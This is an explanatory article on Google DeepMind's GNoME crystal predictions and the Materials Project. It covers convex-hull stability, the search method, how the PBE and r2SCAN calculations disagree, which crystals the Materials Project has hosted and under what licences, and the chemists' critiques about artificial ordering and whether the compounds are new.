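# The Materials Project and Google DeepMind's GNoME crystal predictions

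## How the Materials Project's data led to GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

The Materials Project is a free online database of crystals and their calculated properties. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) in California runs it, and researchers in universities and companies use it to find materials worth making. In November 2023 Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, reported that neural networks first trained on this database had helped it find 2.2 million new crystals, 381,000 of them stable. DeepMind called the networks and the search that used them GNoME, short for Graph Networks for Materials Exploration. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as a roughly tenfold increase in the number of known stable materials.

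Both numbers depend on a narrow, technical sense of "stable", and the gap between them is easy to misread.

### The Materials Project

The Materials Project grew out of the Materials Genome Project, which Gerbrand Ceder started at MIT in 2006. MIT News reported that Ceder wanted a "Google of material properties" that would bring together data scattered across many sources, most of them not searchable. A joint team from Berkeley Lab and MIT opened the website in late 2011, which then held the structures and energies of more than 15,000 inorganic compounds, according to Berkeley Lab (2011). Kristin Persson, one of the founding scientists, is now the project's director.

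The Materials Project has become a standard tool. In January 2026 Berkeley Lab (2026) counted more than 650,000 registered users, over 200,000 materials and some 32,000 citations in journals. Toyota's research institute develops materials with its data and tools, and Microsoft used it to train MatterGen, a model that proposes new crystals. Researchers typically use it to screen thousands of entries by a calculated property, then try to make the few that pass. In one such search, researchers screened more than 5,000 compounds and synthesized a manganese–antimony magnet that shows promise for cooling.

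The database mainly covers the structures and energies of crystals, and has less data on other properties. *Accelerated data-driven materials science with the Materials Project* (Horton, Huck and colleagues, 2025) lists about 70,000 electronic band structures, 12,000 sets of elastic constants and only about 1,500 sets of data on lattice vibrations. Many of the structures come from catalogues of experimental work, chiefly the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD). Years before GNoME, the project had also added predicted crystals that nobody had made, by swapping similar elements into known ones.

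### Energy and the convex hull

The energies come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation. The input is the atoms in a crystal's repeating unit and their positions. The software computes the energy of the electrons around those atoms, then adjusts the atoms' positions and the unit's shape until the energy stops falling, a process called relaxation. The output is a total energy at absolute zero, which excludes the effects of heat.

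The repeating unit also has to be perfectly ordered, with each position occupied by a single element. Real compounds are often disordered, for example when two elements share the same positions at random. Horton and colleagues explain that the Materials Project then has to construct an ordered approximation before it can calculate anything.

Versions of DFT differ in how they approximate the interaction between electrons. GNoME used a fast version, PBE, for its stability claims and a newer, slower one, r2SCAN, for checks. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, points out that "PBE" is shorthand here for the Materials Project's full procedure. That procedure adds a term for eight transition metals in oxides and fluorides, plus a set of empirical corrections.

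A compound's total energy means little on its own. Subtracting the energies of its pure elements gives the formation energy. If this is negative, the compound will not decompose into its elements, but it may still decompose into other compounds. In *Review of computational approaches to predict the thermodynamic stability of inorganic solids*, Bartel reports that about 55% of 85,014 compounds from the Materials Project had a negative formation energy but were still unstable.

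The proper comparison is therefore with every mixture of known compounds that has the same overall composition. The convex hull is the lowest energy that any compound or mixture can reach at each composition. A crystal on the hull counts as stable, while one above it could lower its energy by separating into compounds on the hull. That drop is the decomposition energy, given in electronvolts (eV) or thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. For a crystal on the hull, the decomposition energy is zero or negative and measures how far the crystal lies below the hull that would exist without it.

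An invented example shows how the hull moves. Elements A and B each have energy 0, and the only known compound, AB, has an energy of −0.50 eV per atom. The hull is two straight lines, one from A down to AB and the other from AB up to B.

A search now produces a candidate, A₃B, with an energy of −0.30 eV per atom. The competing mixture, with half its atoms in pure A and half in AB, has an energy of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−0.50) = −0.25 eV per atom. A₃B is 0.05 eV per atom lower, so it counts as a new stable crystal by the standard of the day.

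The search then finds A₂B, at −0.45. The old mixture of A and AB reaches only −0.33 at this composition, so A₂B is also a discovery, and a better one than A₃B. But four atoms of A₃B can now separate into one atom of pure A and three atoms' worth of A₂B, with an energy of 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × (−0.45) = −0.34. A₃B, at −0.30, is therefore about 0.04 above the new hull.

| Candidate | Energy (eV per atom) | Earlier hull at that composition | Final hull at that composition | Result |
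|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₃B | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.34 | Below the earlier hull, above the final one |
| A₂B | −0.45 | −0.33 | −0.45 | Below the earlier hull, on the final one |

GNoME's 2.2 million crystals include both those like A₃B and those like A₂B, all of which fell below the hull of the earlier databases. The 381,000 are the crystals like A₂B, which were still on the hull after DeepMind had added all its own finds. Roughly five in six dropped out because the search found lower-energy alternatives, not because their calculations were wrong. Likewise, two arrangements of the same atoms may both fall below the old hull, but only the lower one can stay on the new hull.

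The process has no natural end, because new compounds can only lower the hull. Merchant and colleagues say that later discoveries could leave their own crystals above it.

### What Berkeley supplied

All of the GNoME paper's authors worked at Google, either at DeepMind or at Google Research. Berkeley Lab provided what its announcement called "workflows and data" but did not run the search.

GNoME's first networks were trained on a 2018 snapshot of the Materials Project with about 69,000 materials. This appears to be a benchmark set from the University of California San Diego. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2018), in *Graph Networks as a Universal Machine Learning Framework for Molecules and Crystals*, downloaded 69,640 crystals on 1 June 2018 and kept the set fixed as a test for others, because the live database kept changing. Merchant and colleagues cite that group's network as the one to outperform.

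DeepMind also adopted the Materials Project's standard calculation settings and the open-source software that applies them. It made a few changes, such as using newer descriptions of the inner electrons for lithium, sodium, magnesium, germanium and gallium. Bartel stresses that a hull is meaningful only if every energy on it was calculated with the same procedure, since much of DFT's error cancels when such energies are compared. DeepMind recalculated the stable crystals from the earlier databases and kept the lower energy wherever it had two.

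Finally, a March 2021 snapshot of the Materials Project did two jobs. Together with the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD), another public collection of DFT results, it supplied the parent crystals that GNoME modified to make candidates, and it set the hull that those candidates had to beat. (The paper's Methods section dates the OQMD snapshot to June 2021 instead.)

In its announcement, DeepMind thanks Persson and Ceder, among others, for discussions. Berkeley Lab agreed to host the stable crystals, and the Materials Project had added about 117,000 of them by June 2026, according to its *Database Versions*.

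### How the search worked

In each round, GNoME generates candidate crystals, uses a neural network to discard most of them, runs density functional theory (DFT) calculations on the rest, and trains a better network on the results for the next round.

Most of the machinery for generating candidates starts from a known crystal and swaps elements. To decide which swaps are plausible, DeepMind adapted a 2011 statistical model by Geoffroy Hautier, Ceder and others, several of whom also worked on the Materials Project's launch. The model gives the probability that a set of ions X can replace a set X′ as

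$$p(X,X') \approx \frac{\exp\left(\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(X,X')\right)}{Z}$$

Here each $f_i$ is 1 if a particular pair of ions swaps and 0 if not, $\lambda_i$ is the weight of that pair, and $Z$ scales the result into a probability. In the original model, rare or unseen swaps had negative weights, which steered predictions towards known chemistry. Merchant and colleagues set the negative weights to zero. They also rejected any result whose composition already appeared in the Materials Project or OQMD.

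Ordinary substitution replaces every atom of an element, so it misses whole families of compounds. For example, replacing all of B in a perovskite, a common type of oxide with the formula A₂B₂O₆, gives another perovskite. Making a double perovskite, A₂BB′O₆, requires replacing only half of B, which ordinary substitution cannot do. DeepMind therefore used symmetry-aware partial substitution. The software sorts an element's atoms into groups that are equivalent under the crystal's symmetry, then tries only the partial replacements that are distinct under that symmetry. It replaces some atoms and leaves the others, and each element still has its own positions in the resulting crystal.

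DeepMind also required the charges of the ions to balance in early runs, but later dropped that rule because it limited the number of candidates.

Merchant and colleagues traced the 381,000 stable crystals back to the structures they were derived from in the earlier databases, and attributed 232,477 of the crystals, or 61%, to partial substitution.

The two kinds of substitution produced more than a billion candidates over the whole project, far too many to evaluate with DFT, so a graph network filtered them. The network represents a crystal as a graph in which each atom is a node and an edge joins any two atoms less than 4 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Over several steps, each node updates its numbers using those of its neighbours. The network then pools the nodes' numbers, and a final layer uses the result to predict the crystal's energy.

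The networks learn from relaxed crystals, but a newly substituted crystal has its atoms slightly out of place. To compensate, GNoME predicted each candidate's energy at 20 volumes, from 80% to 120% of the starting volume, and kept the lowest. It took the median prediction of ten networks, which was more reliable. It also set a loose threshold of 50 meV per atom, so that crystals that looked slightly unstable before relaxation could still pass. For each composition, only the structure with the lowest predicted energy went on to DFT.

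The other method of generating candidates does not start from a parent crystal. A separate network takes only a chemical formula and predicts whether a stable arrangement of it exists. DeepMind generated the formulas using rules about the usual charges of ions, but loosened those rules because the strict version excludes real compounds such as Li₁₅Si₄. If the network predicted that a formula was within 50 meV per atom of stability, the software generated 100 random but physically sensible structures and relaxed them with DFT. For some formulas, only a handful of the 100 calculations converged, and Merchant and colleagues could not work out why.

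Those failures also skewed the training data, because a formula with few finished runs tends to look less stable than it is. When the team kept only formulas with at least ten finished runs, the network's average error fell from 60 to 40 meV per atom.

DeepMind used DFT for the final evaluation of candidates, whatever their origin. Each of the 381,000 crystals on the list therefore has an energy calculated with conventional DFT, and the neural networks chose which candidates to calculate. DeepMind ran six rounds of this process, adding all the results to the training data for the next round and using the stable crystals as parents for further substitution.

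Chen and colleagues' network had an average error of 28 meV per atom on the 2018 data. DeepMind's first version had an error of 21 meV per atom, and its last had an error of 11. These two figures are only roughly comparable, because the first is for Materials Project crystals and the second is for relaxed structures after training on a much larger collection. The team split the data by chemical formula so that no formula appeared in both the training set and the test set.

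That 11 meV error is relative to DFT, though, which has errors of its own. For 135 reactions that form one oxide from two simpler ones, Bartel gives an average gap of 24 meV per atom between experiment and the family of approximations that includes PBE. Aduru cites 70 meV per atom for PBE over a broader set of 646 decomposition reactions. By the last round, the network's predictions were closer to DFT than DFT is to experiment, so improving the network further would do little to settle whether the crystals are really stable.

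The hit rate is the share of candidates that DFT confirmed as stable against the Materials Project. When GNoME had a structure to work from, the rate rose from under 6% in the first round to above 80% in the last. When it had only a composition, the rate rose from under 3% to 33%. At these final rates, a discovery took one or two relaxations with a structure but about 300 attempted relaxations with only a composition, because a composition counts as a hit if any of its 100 random structures comes out stable. A candidate could also count as a hit without reaching the final list, as A₃B in the example above would have.

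The relaxations also yielded the forces on atoms, which DeepMind used to train an interatomic potential, a network that predicts those forces quickly enough to simulate atoms in motion. Merchant and colleagues tested it on 623 compositions absent from its training data, to identify those in which ions move unusually fast. They found that its errors shrank steadily as the training set grew.

### What the totals count

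DeepMind counted 48,000 crystals on the hull before GNoME. Experimenters had reported about 20,000 of them, and earlier computational searches had added the other 28,000. GNoME added 381,000 new crystals, but the total rose to 421,000 rather than 429,000 because the new crystals displaced at least 5,000 of the old ones from the hull.

The new total is nearly nine times the July 2023 count of 48,000 and twelve times the 2021 count of 35,000. Merchant and colleagues call the increase "almost an order of magnitude" in the results and "more than an order of magnitude" in the conclusion. The base matters more than the exact factor.

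Only a tenth of the ICSD's about 200,000 entries are in that base, because the rest do not count as computationally stable. Bartel notes that chemists have made many thousands of materials that DFT places above the hull. Diamond is a familiar example, and *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) uses it to illustrate a form of carbon that is less stable than another. The ninefold growth was in the set of crystals on a calculated hull, which is much smaller than the set of materials people know how to make.

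The same announcement equates the 2.2 million crystals with "about 800 years' worth of knowledge". This figure seems to be based on earlier computational searches, which had found 28,000 stable materials in a decade, or 2,800 a year. At that rate, finding 2.2 million would take 786 years. But the 28,000 were on the hull, and most of the 2.2 million are not on the final hull. Finding the 380,000 that are would take about 136 years.

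DeepMind's public list of stable crystals has grown since then. It originally included only crystals on the hull, to within 0.05 meV per atom. Later releases widened the margin to 1 meV, Aduru reports, and by October 2026 the file had 554,054 entries. If the looser rule explains most of that growth, a very large number of GNoME's crystals are so close to the hull that a slightly different calculation could change whether they count as stable.

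## A second calculation, and which crystals the Materials Project hosts

PBE is one of several ways to approximate a crystal's energy, so a natural test of the GNoME list is to recalculate the energies another way and count how many crystals stay stable. DeepMind has released energies calculated with a second method, r2SCAN, for 139,541 of the crystals. The Materials Project also used r2SCAN when it chose which GNoME crystals to host first.

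### Why the two calculations can disagree

At each point in a crystal, PBE estimates part of the interaction between electrons from their density and how steeply that density changes. r2SCAN also uses their kinetic energy, which helps it distinguish between kinds of chemical bonds. Merchant and colleagues found that r2SCAN calculations ran five times slower on average. To save time, they relaxed each crystal with PBE, relaxed the result again with r2SCAN, and then calculated a final energy.

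Changing the approximation shifts the energies of both a crystal and its competitors. Suppose PBE puts a crystal 20 meV per atom below the best competing mixture. If r2SCAN lowers the crystal's energy by 100 meV per atom and the mixture's by 130, the crystal ends up 10 meV per atom above the mixture and no longer counts as stable.

Only an uneven shift can do this. If r2SCAN changed the energy of each element $e$ by a fixed amount $\delta_e$ per atom, whatever compound it was in, a crystal containing a fraction $x_e$ of each element would shift by

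$$\sum_e x_e\,\delta_e$$

Aduru rules out a constant offset for each element as the cause of the disagreements. A compound and its competing mixture contain the same elements in the same proportions, so such an offset would shift both energies by the same amount and leave the decomposition energy unchanged. The disagreements must therefore come from a shift that depends on the compound.

The shifts are large compared with the margins. Aduru compared four-element oxides containing a 3d metal (scandium to zinc) with four-element intermetallics (compounds made of metals) without one. On average, r2SCAN moved the oxides 15 meV per atom towards instability and the intermetallics 9 meV towards stability. The shifts for individual crystals varied widely, with standard deviations of 56 meV for the oxides and 24 meV for the intermetallics. The typical crystal in either group is only about 20 meV below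 the PBE hull.

The PBE and r2SCAN calculations differ in more than the approximation. The PBE energies include the Materials Project's empirical corrections, while the r2SCAN energies have no documented corrections. The relaxed structures and the descriptions of the inner electrons can also differ.

### How many crystals stay stable

When DeepMind checked its predictions with r2SCAN, 84% of the new two- and three-element crystals stayed stable, as did 86.8% of the four-element crystals it tested. Merchant and colleagues give 90% as the comparable figure for the Materials Project. They did not break the results down by chemistry.

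Aduru did so in October 2026, using all 139,541 recalculated crystals. Overall, 13.0% lose their stability when the competitors come from the Materials Project. This agrees with DeepMind's figures to within about a point. The rate is 25.8% when the competitors come from every available source, which Aduru takes to include GNoME's other crystals. Both rates vary widely with chemistry:

| Crystals | Number | Unstable against the Materials Project hull | Unstable against the hull of all entries |
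|---|---|---|---|
| All recalculated crystals | 139,541 | 13.0% | 25.8% |
| Four-element oxides with a 3d metal | 2,478 | 30.7% | 37.4% |
| Four-element intermetallics without one | 5,025 | 4.0% | 14.5% |

(The oxides and intermetallics in the table exclude compounds of the lanthanides, the rare-earth metals from lanthanum to lutetium.)

The 25.8% figure is closer to DeepMind's headline claim, since the 381,000 crystals had to be stable against GNoME's other finds as well as older compounds. It is also less certain, because DeepMind has not documented how it built the larger hull for r2SCAN. OQMD has no r2SCAN energies, so that hull may mix the two approximations.

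The two calculations disagree most often on crystals containing iron, 42.8% of which become unstable in the second. The extra term that the PBE procedure adds for iron in oxides and fluorides does not seem to explain this. Iron has its smallest effect in oxides, where 24% of crystals with iron become unstable, compared with 19% of those without. Among borides, carbides and silicides, which do not get the extra term, the figures are 54% and 13%.

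Aduru suggests magnetism as a possible cause but did not test this. Earlier work found that r2SCAN overestimates the magnetic moment of iron by 24%, which could distort the energies of iron compounds and their competitors by different amounts. If magnetism is the cause, many of the iron crystals that fail the second calculation do so because of an error in r2SCAN, and their original PBE results were better.

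The 13% is therefore the rate at which the two methods disagree, not an error rate. r2SCAN is more accurate than PBE for formation energies on average, but its advantage is much less clear for decomposition energies, which determine stability. SCAN, r2SCAN's predecessor, has an average error of 59 meV per atom on decomposition reactions, slightly below PBE's 70. For intermetallics, PBE and r2SCAN are about equally accurate. Both calculations also assume a perfectly ordered crystal, so their agreement is not evidence against site disorder.

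Of 22,756 previously catalogued Materials Project entries that are stable under PBE and have r2SCAN data, 14.9% lose their stability under r2SCAN, slightly more than for GNoME. When Aduru compares only groups with similar chemistry, the rate is higher for GNoME, at 15.5% against 14.0% for the catalogued materials. The largest gap is in four-element oxides with a 3d metal, at 30.7% against 13.3%. Aduru calls this comparison exploratory, partly because it does not match the crystals on their distance from the hull.

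One reason to expect a somewhat higher rate for GNoME is that its search selected crystals that were stable according to PBE. Some will have passed because PBE's error made them look more stable than they are, and those should tend to fail a different calculation.

DeepMind has not explained how it selected the 139,541 crystals, which are not a random sample. It recalculated almost a third of the three- and four-element crystals on the current list. Compounds of five or more elements make up a third of the list, and Merchant and colleagues present them as one of GNoME's main advances, but DeepMind recalculated only 229 of the 177,392 with five elements and none of the 4,792 with six.

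Even for simpler crystals, the rate is uncertain because some results are missing. Aduru reweighted the results for crystals of up to four elements to allow for differences in composition, size and distance from the hull, which changed the rate only from 13.4% to 12.7%. Reweighting cannot correct for selection on properties missing from the data. Without any assumptions about the crystals that DeepMind did not recalculate, the rate could be anywhere from 4.3% to 72.3%.

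Aduru, the paper's only author, founded Accretion Labs, a materials-informatics company, and declares this as a competing interest. The code and input data are public. The most practical result is about which crystals to recalculate next. Recalculating a random 20% of the crystals would find 20% of the disagreements. Recalculating the 20% closest to the PBE hull would find 40%, and also taking chemistry into account when choosing them would raise that to 46%.

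### What the Materials Project has added

In November 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) and Berkeley Lab both announced that about 380,000 stable crystals would go into the Materials Project, which was already processing them. The Materials Project changelog records much slower progress:

| Date | GNoME crystals | Change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | About 380,000 | Promised |
| First batch | 2,047 | Added |
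| 12 December 2024 | 2,047 | Withdrawn to make way for a larger release |
| 20 December 2024 | 15,483 | Added |
| 18 April 2025 | About 30,000 | Added |
| 8 June 2026 | 74,052 | Added, for a stated total of 117,000 |

The next release, on 19 October 2026, added no GNoME crystals, so the project hosts about 31% of what DeepMind promised almost three years earlier.

The changelog misprints the April 2025 figure as "30,00". In *Number of materials in GNoME Explorer*, a question on the project's forum, Ballmer counted 45,608 GNoME crystals on the website before the 2026 release, which implies that the April batch had about 30,100. Adding the 74,052 from June to Ballmer's count gives about 119,700, which is about 2,700 more than the stated total. The changelog doesn't explain the difference.

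Materials Project staff told Ballmer that they were releasing about 119,000 crystals "initially determined to be stable" with r2SCAN. These crystals probably came from DeepMind's own r2SCAN file, because about 121,000 of the file's 139,541 crystals are stable against the Materials Project hull. The Materials Project also ran its own calculations. A newsletter that casfrueh quotes in *DeepMind GNoME project* describes single-point calculations on 120,000 of the crystals, which find a crystal's energy without relaxing it again.

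The GNoME crystals on the Materials Project are therefore a filtered set. Most of the crystals that failed the second calculation are missing, and if staff did work from DeepMind's file, nearly all those with five or more elements are missing too. The hosted crystals are better supported than GNoME's full list, but the filtering makes them a poor sample for judging it. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri used the first 2,047 hosted crystals in their 2024 critique.

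Staff said they released the crystals in stages so they could watch the load on the database and make sure it stayed fast before the jump of 74,000 entries. They still plan to add the rest of the 381,000, and the changelog lists a future "final bulk release" without a date.

### Why the list has three different sizes

The 2023 paper counted 381,000 stable crystals. The public file had 384,870 entries, about 1% more, when critics examined it in January 2024. It later grew to 554,054 entries, mostly because of the looser cut-off of 1 meV per atom.

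DeepMind loosened the cut-off in August 2024, according to the repository for Google DeepMind's *Materials Discovery* (2023), and the list passed 520,000 crystals. More than 130,000 of the additions were therefore crystals that DeepMind had already calculated and found to be very slightly above the hull, which means they are not stable by the paper's original standard.

But their exclusion had little physical meaning, because 1 meV is far smaller than the 24 to 56 meV variation in the shift from PBE to r2SCAN within the groups Aduru compared.

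Aduru also found 22,498 crystals in the r2SCAN file that were no longer in the main file, including all 6,265 that contain ytterbium. The Materials Project temporarily withdrew its own ytterbium compounds in November 2023 because a faulty description of the element's inner electrons was giving wrong energies. DeepMind may have dropped its ytterbium crystals for the same reason, but Aduru could establish only that the two files do not match.

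### Who may use the crystals

The Materials Project offers its core data under a Creative Commons Attribution licence. Its *Terms of Use* allow anyone to copy, share and adapt the data, including for profit, as long as they credit the project. DeepMind released the GNoME data under the non-commercial version of that licence. Berkeley Lab's announcement had described the new data as "freely available to researchers", which is true for academic work but not for a company developing a product.

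When a forum user called mole asked how to download the first batch, staff replied that people could only browse it on the website because the project did not yet have a way to make each user accept the separate licence. Users now have to opt in before they can search or download GNoME crystals, and the download tool leaves them out for anyone registered as a commercial user. According to the Materials Project's *Access-controlled Data* page, copying the database directly from cloud storage bypasses this filter, but the terms still apply.

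### The October 2026 correction

The October 2026 release fixed an error in how the Materials Project combines PBE and r2SCAN energies. The project needs to combine them because its r2SCAN data are incomplete. Aduru retrieved stability data for 152,426 entries under PBE that month, but for only 37,123 under r2SCAN. Where r2SCAN data are incomplete, the Materials Project keeps the PBE hull and uses r2SCAN only for the energy differences between structures of the same composition.

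This procedure had produced some odd results. Warford pointed out in *No Stable Allotrope of Prometheum (Pr)* that no form of praseodymium, a pure element, counted as stable. Its most stable form was 8 meV per atom above the combined hull, but it was stable when staff used r2SCAN alone.

The correction does not appear to change the stability of any GNoME crystal. It applies only to the combined data and does not alter the r2SCAN hulls. GNoME entries have only r2SCAN energies, and staff said in the forum thread *Energy above hull calculation from formation energy* that the project had not released combined stability data for them. The project's access page still lists GNoME crystals in the tables of calculations, materials and summaries, but not in those for stability and phase diagrams.

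Users can still get wrong results if they combine energies from the two approximations themselves. In another thread, *Ehull mismatch*, a user compared the GNoME crystal Ta₉NbO₂₅ with ordinary entries and found it 260 meV per atom above the hull, although the website listed it as stable. The user had mixed the two kinds of energy. With r2SCAN energies throughout, the crystal was on the hull.

Even with consistent r2SCAN data, not every hosted crystal is stable. Staff chose the GNoME crystals for their r2SCAN stability, but MnBi₆Pt₂O₁₈, a four-element oxide with a 3d metal, is 10 meV per atom above the project's r2SCAN hull. More crystals may end up above the hull as new competing materials lower it. The Materials Project is recalculating its whole core collection with r2SCAN and had finished about 26% by June 2026.

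## Inspection of the list for new and useful compounds

Cheetham and Seshadri, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, compared GNoME's entries with known compounds to examine three questions that energy calculations cannot settle: whether a predicted crystal is new, whether it is useful, and whether its atoms would take up the predicted positions.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) set three tests for a predicted material. It should be credible (a laboratory could make it), novel (more than a trivial extension of a known compound) and useful (with some evidence of a function). They found "scant evidence" of compounds that pass all three.

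### What the chemists found

Cheetham and Seshadri read the first 250 of the 2,047 GNoME crystals then on the Materials Project website, looking for obvious problems. They also drew ten entries at random from the full list of 384,870 and searched the ICSD for related compounds. Finally, they counted the symmetries of every crystal on the list.

Some of the 250 entries made little chemical sense. TbSmF₃₀ has far more fluorine than its two metal atoms can bind, and the surplus sits in the crystal as F₂ molecules, which no known fluoride contains. Others closely resembled known compounds. K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂ has almost the same dimensions as K₃Nd(PO₄)₂, a laser material from the 1970s, and arsenates often share their structures with phosphates.

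The problem throughout was artificial ordering, in which GNoME gives two nearly identical elements separate positions. For example, TbSmSeO₂ is related to a known compound, La₂SeO₂, which has two lanthanum atoms in each repeating unit, on opposite sides of a centre of symmetry (a point through which every atom has an identical partner). GNoME puts terbium in one of these positions and samarium in the other. The two atoms are no longer identical, so the centre of symmetry disappears and the crystal looks like a different structure.

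But both metals carry a charge of +3, and their radii are similar, at 0.92 and 0.96 ångströms, so neither is likely to occupy one position much more often than the other. Cheetham and Seshadri expect the atoms to mix at random, which would make the two positions the same on average and restore the centre of symmetry. The compound would then have the La₂SeO₂ structure with edges 3–4% shorter.

All ten of the random entries also had a relative in the ICSD. These are four of them:

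| GNoME entry | Known relative | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁ | Zr₄Ir₂N | Hafnium, zirconium and niobium probably share positions |
| Ac₄P₈S₂₈Tl₈ | La₂P₄S₁₄Rb₄ | Actinium resembles lanthanum, and thallium resembles rubidium |
| Cu₈P₄SrTm | CaCu₄P₂ | Strontium and thulium replace calcium |
| Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈ | Ge₃.₉Nb₂₀.₄Rh₅.₉ | Same symmetry and similar dimensions |

The first entry has 16 atoms of hafnium, zirconium and niobium combined, 8 of iridium and 4 of nitrogen, which is the same 4:2:1 ratio as in Zr₄Ir₂N. Only the last entry has the same space group (the label for a crystal's full set of symmetries) as its related compound. Most of the others have lower symmetry, as artificial ordering would produce.

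The space groups of the whole list show the same pattern. The four most common all lack a centre of symmetry, and their counts add up to 35% of the list (the review's text gives about 34%). In the ICSD, only one of the 24 most common space groups lacks a centre, and it accounts for 1% of structures. The ICSD's two most common groups account for about 16% of its structures but about 2% of GNoME's.

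This is the review's strongest evidence, because it doesn't depend on which entries the chemists happened to read. But it does not establish the cause, because many real compounds lose symmetry when they cool, and GNoME's calculations are for absolute zero. Cheetham and Seshadri saw no sign of such symmetry loss in the entries they examined.

### Why similar elements mix

At absolute zero, the arrangement with the lowest energy wins, however small its advantage. At higher temperatures, a crystal minimises its free energy, $E - TS$, where $E$ is energy, $T$ is temperature and $S$ is entropy, which grows with the number of ways to arrange the atoms. When two elements mix at random in equal parts, each shared position contributes an entropy of $k\ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 K, a typical temperature for making such compounds, this lowers the free energy per mixed position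 by

$$kT\ln 2 = 8.62\times10^{-5}\ \text{eV/K} \times 1{,}000\ \text{K} \times 0.693 \approx 0.06\ \text{eV}$$

Two of the five atoms in TbSmSeO₂ are on mixed positions, so random mixing lowers the free energy by about 0.024 eV per atom at 1,000 K. The ordered form can be stable at that temperature only if ordering lowers the energy by more than that.

Song, Law and Cheng (2026), in *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis*, calculated the energy needed to rearrange similar elements in 23 GNoME entries and ten experimental crystals. They used DFT to relax every distinct arrangement of those elements over their positions. Rearrangement took a median of 0.0001 eV per atom in the GNoME crystals and 0.036 in the experimental ones. The arrangements were interchangeable below 300 K, roughly room temperature, in 18 of the 23 GNoME crystals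 and none of the experimental ones.

According to the simple formula above, TbSmSeO₂ would be disordered above about 4 K if ordering lowered its energy by only 0.0001 eV per atom, but would stay ordered up to about 1,500 K if ordering lowered it by 0.036 eV per atom.

The 23 entries came from a suspect group, so the proportion of 18 in 23 can't be applied to the whole list. Song and colleagues first applied a rule that at most two-thirds of the positions in a crystal's repeating unit should be distinct under its symmetry. TbSmSeO₂ breaks this rule because all five of its positions are distinct. If terbium and samarium are treated as one element, only three of the five are distinct, and the compound meets the rule.

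In a random sample of 5,000 GNoME entries, 41% broke the rule, compared with about 8% of the experimental crystals used to set it. Song and colleagues examined 150 of the rule-breakers and found a pair of similar elements in 113. When they gave each pair a single label, 78% of the 113 satisfied the rule. The 23 entries came from this group. Together, the two samples suggest that about 31% of the list breaks the rule and contains such a pair. This is not an estimate of all disorder, because a disordered crystal can still satisfy the rule.

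Song and colleagues also tested whether poor relaxation could explain the low symmetry. When they relaxed 20 unmodified GNoME crystals again with DFT, the energy fell by a median of only 0.0001 eV per atom, so poor relaxation is not the cause.

### An estimate for the whole list

A group led by Johannes Margraf, a computational chemist at the University of Bayreuth, estimated the total with a neural network. Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (*Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, 2025) trained it on 118,684 experimental structures from the ICSD, 35% of which had elements sharing positions. The network takes only a chemical formula and gives the probability that the compound is disordered in this way. It was right for 90% of test structures, compared with 65% for calling everything ordered.

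The network classified 84% of the 554,054 entries then on GNoME's list as disordered at a probability threshold of 50%, and 80% at 70%. For the Materials Project's entries without an ICSD match, the figures were 47% and 39%.

At the stricter threshold, the network wrongly flagged just under 5% of the ordered test structures as disordered. If that error rate held for GNoME, at least 79% of the list would be disordered. But Jakob and colleagues warn of "a significant degree of uncertainty" because GNoME's compositions are very different from the training data. The 90% accuracy may also be an overestimate. They split the data at random and many structures share a formula, so the same formula could appear in both training and testing.

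There are reasons to expect a high figure anyway. Disorder becomes more common as the number of elements grows, and GNoME's list has many compounds with four or more elements. Jakob and colleagues also suggest that by excluding compositions in older databases, DeepMind removed many combinations known to form ordered crystals and left a disproportionate share of the others.

The network flagged nine of Cheetham and Seshadri's ten random entries, all but the actinium compound. Nobody had made the ten compounds to check, so this shows only that the network's flags matched the two chemists' judgement.

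A laboratory test gives the network more direct support. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 predicted compounds from databases other than GNoME. The network gave 14 of them a disorder probability above 50%, and none of these was shown to form as predicted. Nine of the 14 formed a disordered version of the predicted structure, although X-ray data could not rule out the predicted order in three of those nine. Of the other 20 compounds, eight formed an ordered structure, which matched the prediction in six cases.

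The test covered only three-element compounds, which the team made by melting the elements together in an electric arc. Rapid cooling from such high temperatures can freeze disorder in place, but two of the nine were still disordered after a week at 1,000 °C.

There is therefore good evidence that disorder is common on the GNoME list, but the 80–84% figure is a model's extrapolation. A disordered compound may still be stable. Random mixing lowers the free energy, so a compound with the predicted composition may well form, but without the predicted arrangement of atoms.

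### How many of the compounds are new

Cheetham and Seshadri's comparison shows that many entries have familiar structures, but not that the compounds are already known. Compounds of different elements can share a structure type, or arrangement of atoms. Table salt and magnesium oxide do, but they are different compounds with different uses. Finding a related compound for each of the ten entries therefore does not mean that anyone had made any of the ten.

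The sample of ten is also small. Even if 26% of the compounds on the list had no known relative, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with up to about 100,000 entries with unfamiliar structures, although it gives no reason to think there are that many. Cheetham and Seshadri expect some new structure types on the list, but not many.

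Merchant and colleagues report that software that classifies crystals by structure type found over 45,500 new types among GNoME's stable crystals, compared with 8,000 in the Materials Project. They argue that the new types could not have come from ordinary substitution, which keeps the parent crystal's structure.

Partial substitution can produce a predicted crystal that counts as a new type but may not be one when made in the laboratory. For example, replacing half the samarium in Sm₂SeO₂ with terbium produces a four-element crystal with lower symmetry than its parent, so it counts as a different type. If the two metals mix, the crystal has the same type as its parent. Most of the stable crystals came from partial substitution, so this could affect much of the count of new types.

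A fairer count would merge similar elements before classifying the crystals. Some of the new types should remain, because elements that differ enough in size or charge do form ordered arrangements, as in many double perovskites. Until someone does that count, 45,500 is better read as the number of ordered arrangements than of new structures.

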